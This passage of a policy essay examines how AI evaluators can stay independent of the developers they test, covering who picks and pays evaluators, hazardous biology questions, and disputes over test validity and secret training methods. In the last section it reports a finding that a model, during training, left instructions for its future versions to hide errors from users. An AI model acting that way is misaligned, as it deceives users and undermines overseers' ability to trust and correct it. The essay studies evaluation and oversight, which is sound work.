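The AI Act itself has a stronger power that doesn't depend on the code. Under Article 92, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when it lacks the information to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation, demand access to the model, and fine a developer that refuses. The developer chooses neither the evaluator nor the tests. But this is a power to investigate, and most models will probably go on sale without such an evaluation.

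The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill put before the US Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Licensing would keep out some bad evaluators, but it wouldn't by itself determine which licensed evaluator examines which developer.

### Who picks the evaluator and who pays

A developer that can replace its evaluator hardly needs a veto. Suppose five licensed evaluators would catch 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% of unsafe systems. If they were assigned to developers at random, they would catch 60% on average. If every developer picked the most lenient, only 40% would be caught, even if no developer refused any item. The stricter evaluators would also lose business, which would give them a reason to become more lenient.

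Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AEF-1 standard can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation, and that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. His opening example is an invented evaluator who receives a generous job offer from the company he is evaluating. A rule about who controls the methods wouldn't help there, because the evaluator would choose lenient methods himself. Brundage and colleagues would require cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors.

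Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but with some protections. In the United States, a committee of independent directors hires a listed company's auditor, so managers can't replace it on their own. If the auditor leaves, the company must publicly report any recent disagreement with it over accounting or the scope of the audit, and the auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account. AI developers could adopt that disclosure rule immediately, though it wouldn't solve every problem. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

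Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimated in 2025 at $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors and require them to rotate between companies after a set period. No single company could then drop an evaluator for a harsh report. Companies would lose their individual say over evaluation methods but might still have too much influence as a group, because industry would help develop the fund's list of approved methods, along with academics and non-profits. Rotation would also make evaluators leave just as they had learned how a company's systems work.

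A regulator could instead assign evaluators. Good evidence for this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers made all these changes together, and later added a bonus for accuracy, so the experiment can't show how much assignment alone contributed. Rechecking a chimney's smoke is also easier than rechecking an evaluator's judgement about deception. An assigned AI evaluator might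 lack the right expertise, and a regulator under political pressure could pick badly.

The third option is for evaluators to get their funding from someone other than the developer. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. Accenture takes Anthropic's money, and the two companies already had a joint business group. The AI Evaluator Forum letter says embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they examine.

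People disagree about how independent an evaluator funded by donations is. Adan and colleagues count resources from philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control, because a provider can't withdraw them at will, but count free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with shares in a developer may never interfere, but readers should know about the shares. Koivula and Tlaie add that donations are too unpredictable to support a large field.

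Outside funding doesn't give an evaluator access to an unreleased model. Having a third party assign the evaluator doesn't either, unless the developer is also required to grant that evaluator access.

### Hazardous biology questions

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Good answers to the test questions would be dangerous, and some of the questions might be too, because they reveal which problem to solve. The developer refuses six of the 50 questions on safety grounds.

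The best case for a veto is when the test questions are sensitive, but the developer won't necessarily protect them better than the evaluator, whose specialists already know what they contain. A developer review exposes the questions to more people, and if the test runs on the developer's ordinary servers, the logs may hold both the questions and the answers. The contract should therefore require an isolated system, very few readers and deletion of the answers after scoring. It also shouldn't allow silence to count as consent.

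A government biosecurity specialist would be a suitable arbiter. If the specialist thinks two of the six questions are safe under those conditions, those two can go ahead. The evaluator could replace the other four with tasks that need similar skills but involve a harmless organism. The substitutes might be easier, so the evaluator should report their results separately.

The public can't read the questions either way. UK AISI describes Canadian guidance that favours "selective disclosure", under which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold hazardous datasets. Readers then have to trust that the questions match the description. The specialist could confirm in the report that they match, and why four questions didn't run.

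### A test the developer calls invalid

A developer might instead claim that a test doesn't measure what the evaluator thinks it does, for example because the intrusion test's small, tidy network is so unlike a real company's that the score means nothing.

A developer that calls a test invalid could be right, but invalidity shouldn't be a ground for refusal. If it were, developers could stop most AI tests by raising serious doubts about their validity. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much from results beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

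The evaluator should state what the test is meant to measure, how it works and why it suits that purpose, as ISED recommends. The developer should put its objection in writing before anyone knows the results. The two sides can sometimes settle the objection with evidence. For example, the group could give its forty items to professional security testers and to beginners. If the professionals did no better, that would strongly support the developer's objection. If they did much better, the items would at least measure some relevant skill, although they might still predict attacks on real companies poorly.

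If the dispute continues, the test should run and the report should include the developer's objection. An independent panel could also publish its opinion of the method. Under these terms, an evaluator will sometimes publish a misleading result, which could badly hurt a small company before anyone reads its reply. The panel's opinion should therefore appear with the score.

### A test that exposes a training method

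The hardest case is when the evaluator's question is about the information the developer wants to keep secret. UA.News reports OpenAI's finding that, during training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. An evaluator that wanted to know whether the training had rewarded this would have to examine the rewards and the training data, which may be among the developer's most valuable assets.

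When material is sensitive, the developer has a legitimate ground for restricting who sees it and what they publish, but not for ruling out the evaluator's question. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If even that would expose too much, they suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise the material. This second method needs care, because if the developer's own model writes the summary, the evaluator is relying on the kind of system it is supposed to be checking.

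If the public report gives only the conclusion, the evaluator could give the full version to the company's board and, where the law allows, to a regulator. A second evaluator could examine the same records. Redactions could expire, as the AI Evaluator Forum letter proposes, because a training method that is valuable now may be common knowledge in two years.

These protections would burden the evaluator, because a researcher who has seen the method may have to stay away from competing developers for a year or more, and few people have the skills for this work. If the developer still refuses, the evaluator can report what the model did, but it should state that it draws no conclusion about whether training caused that behavior.
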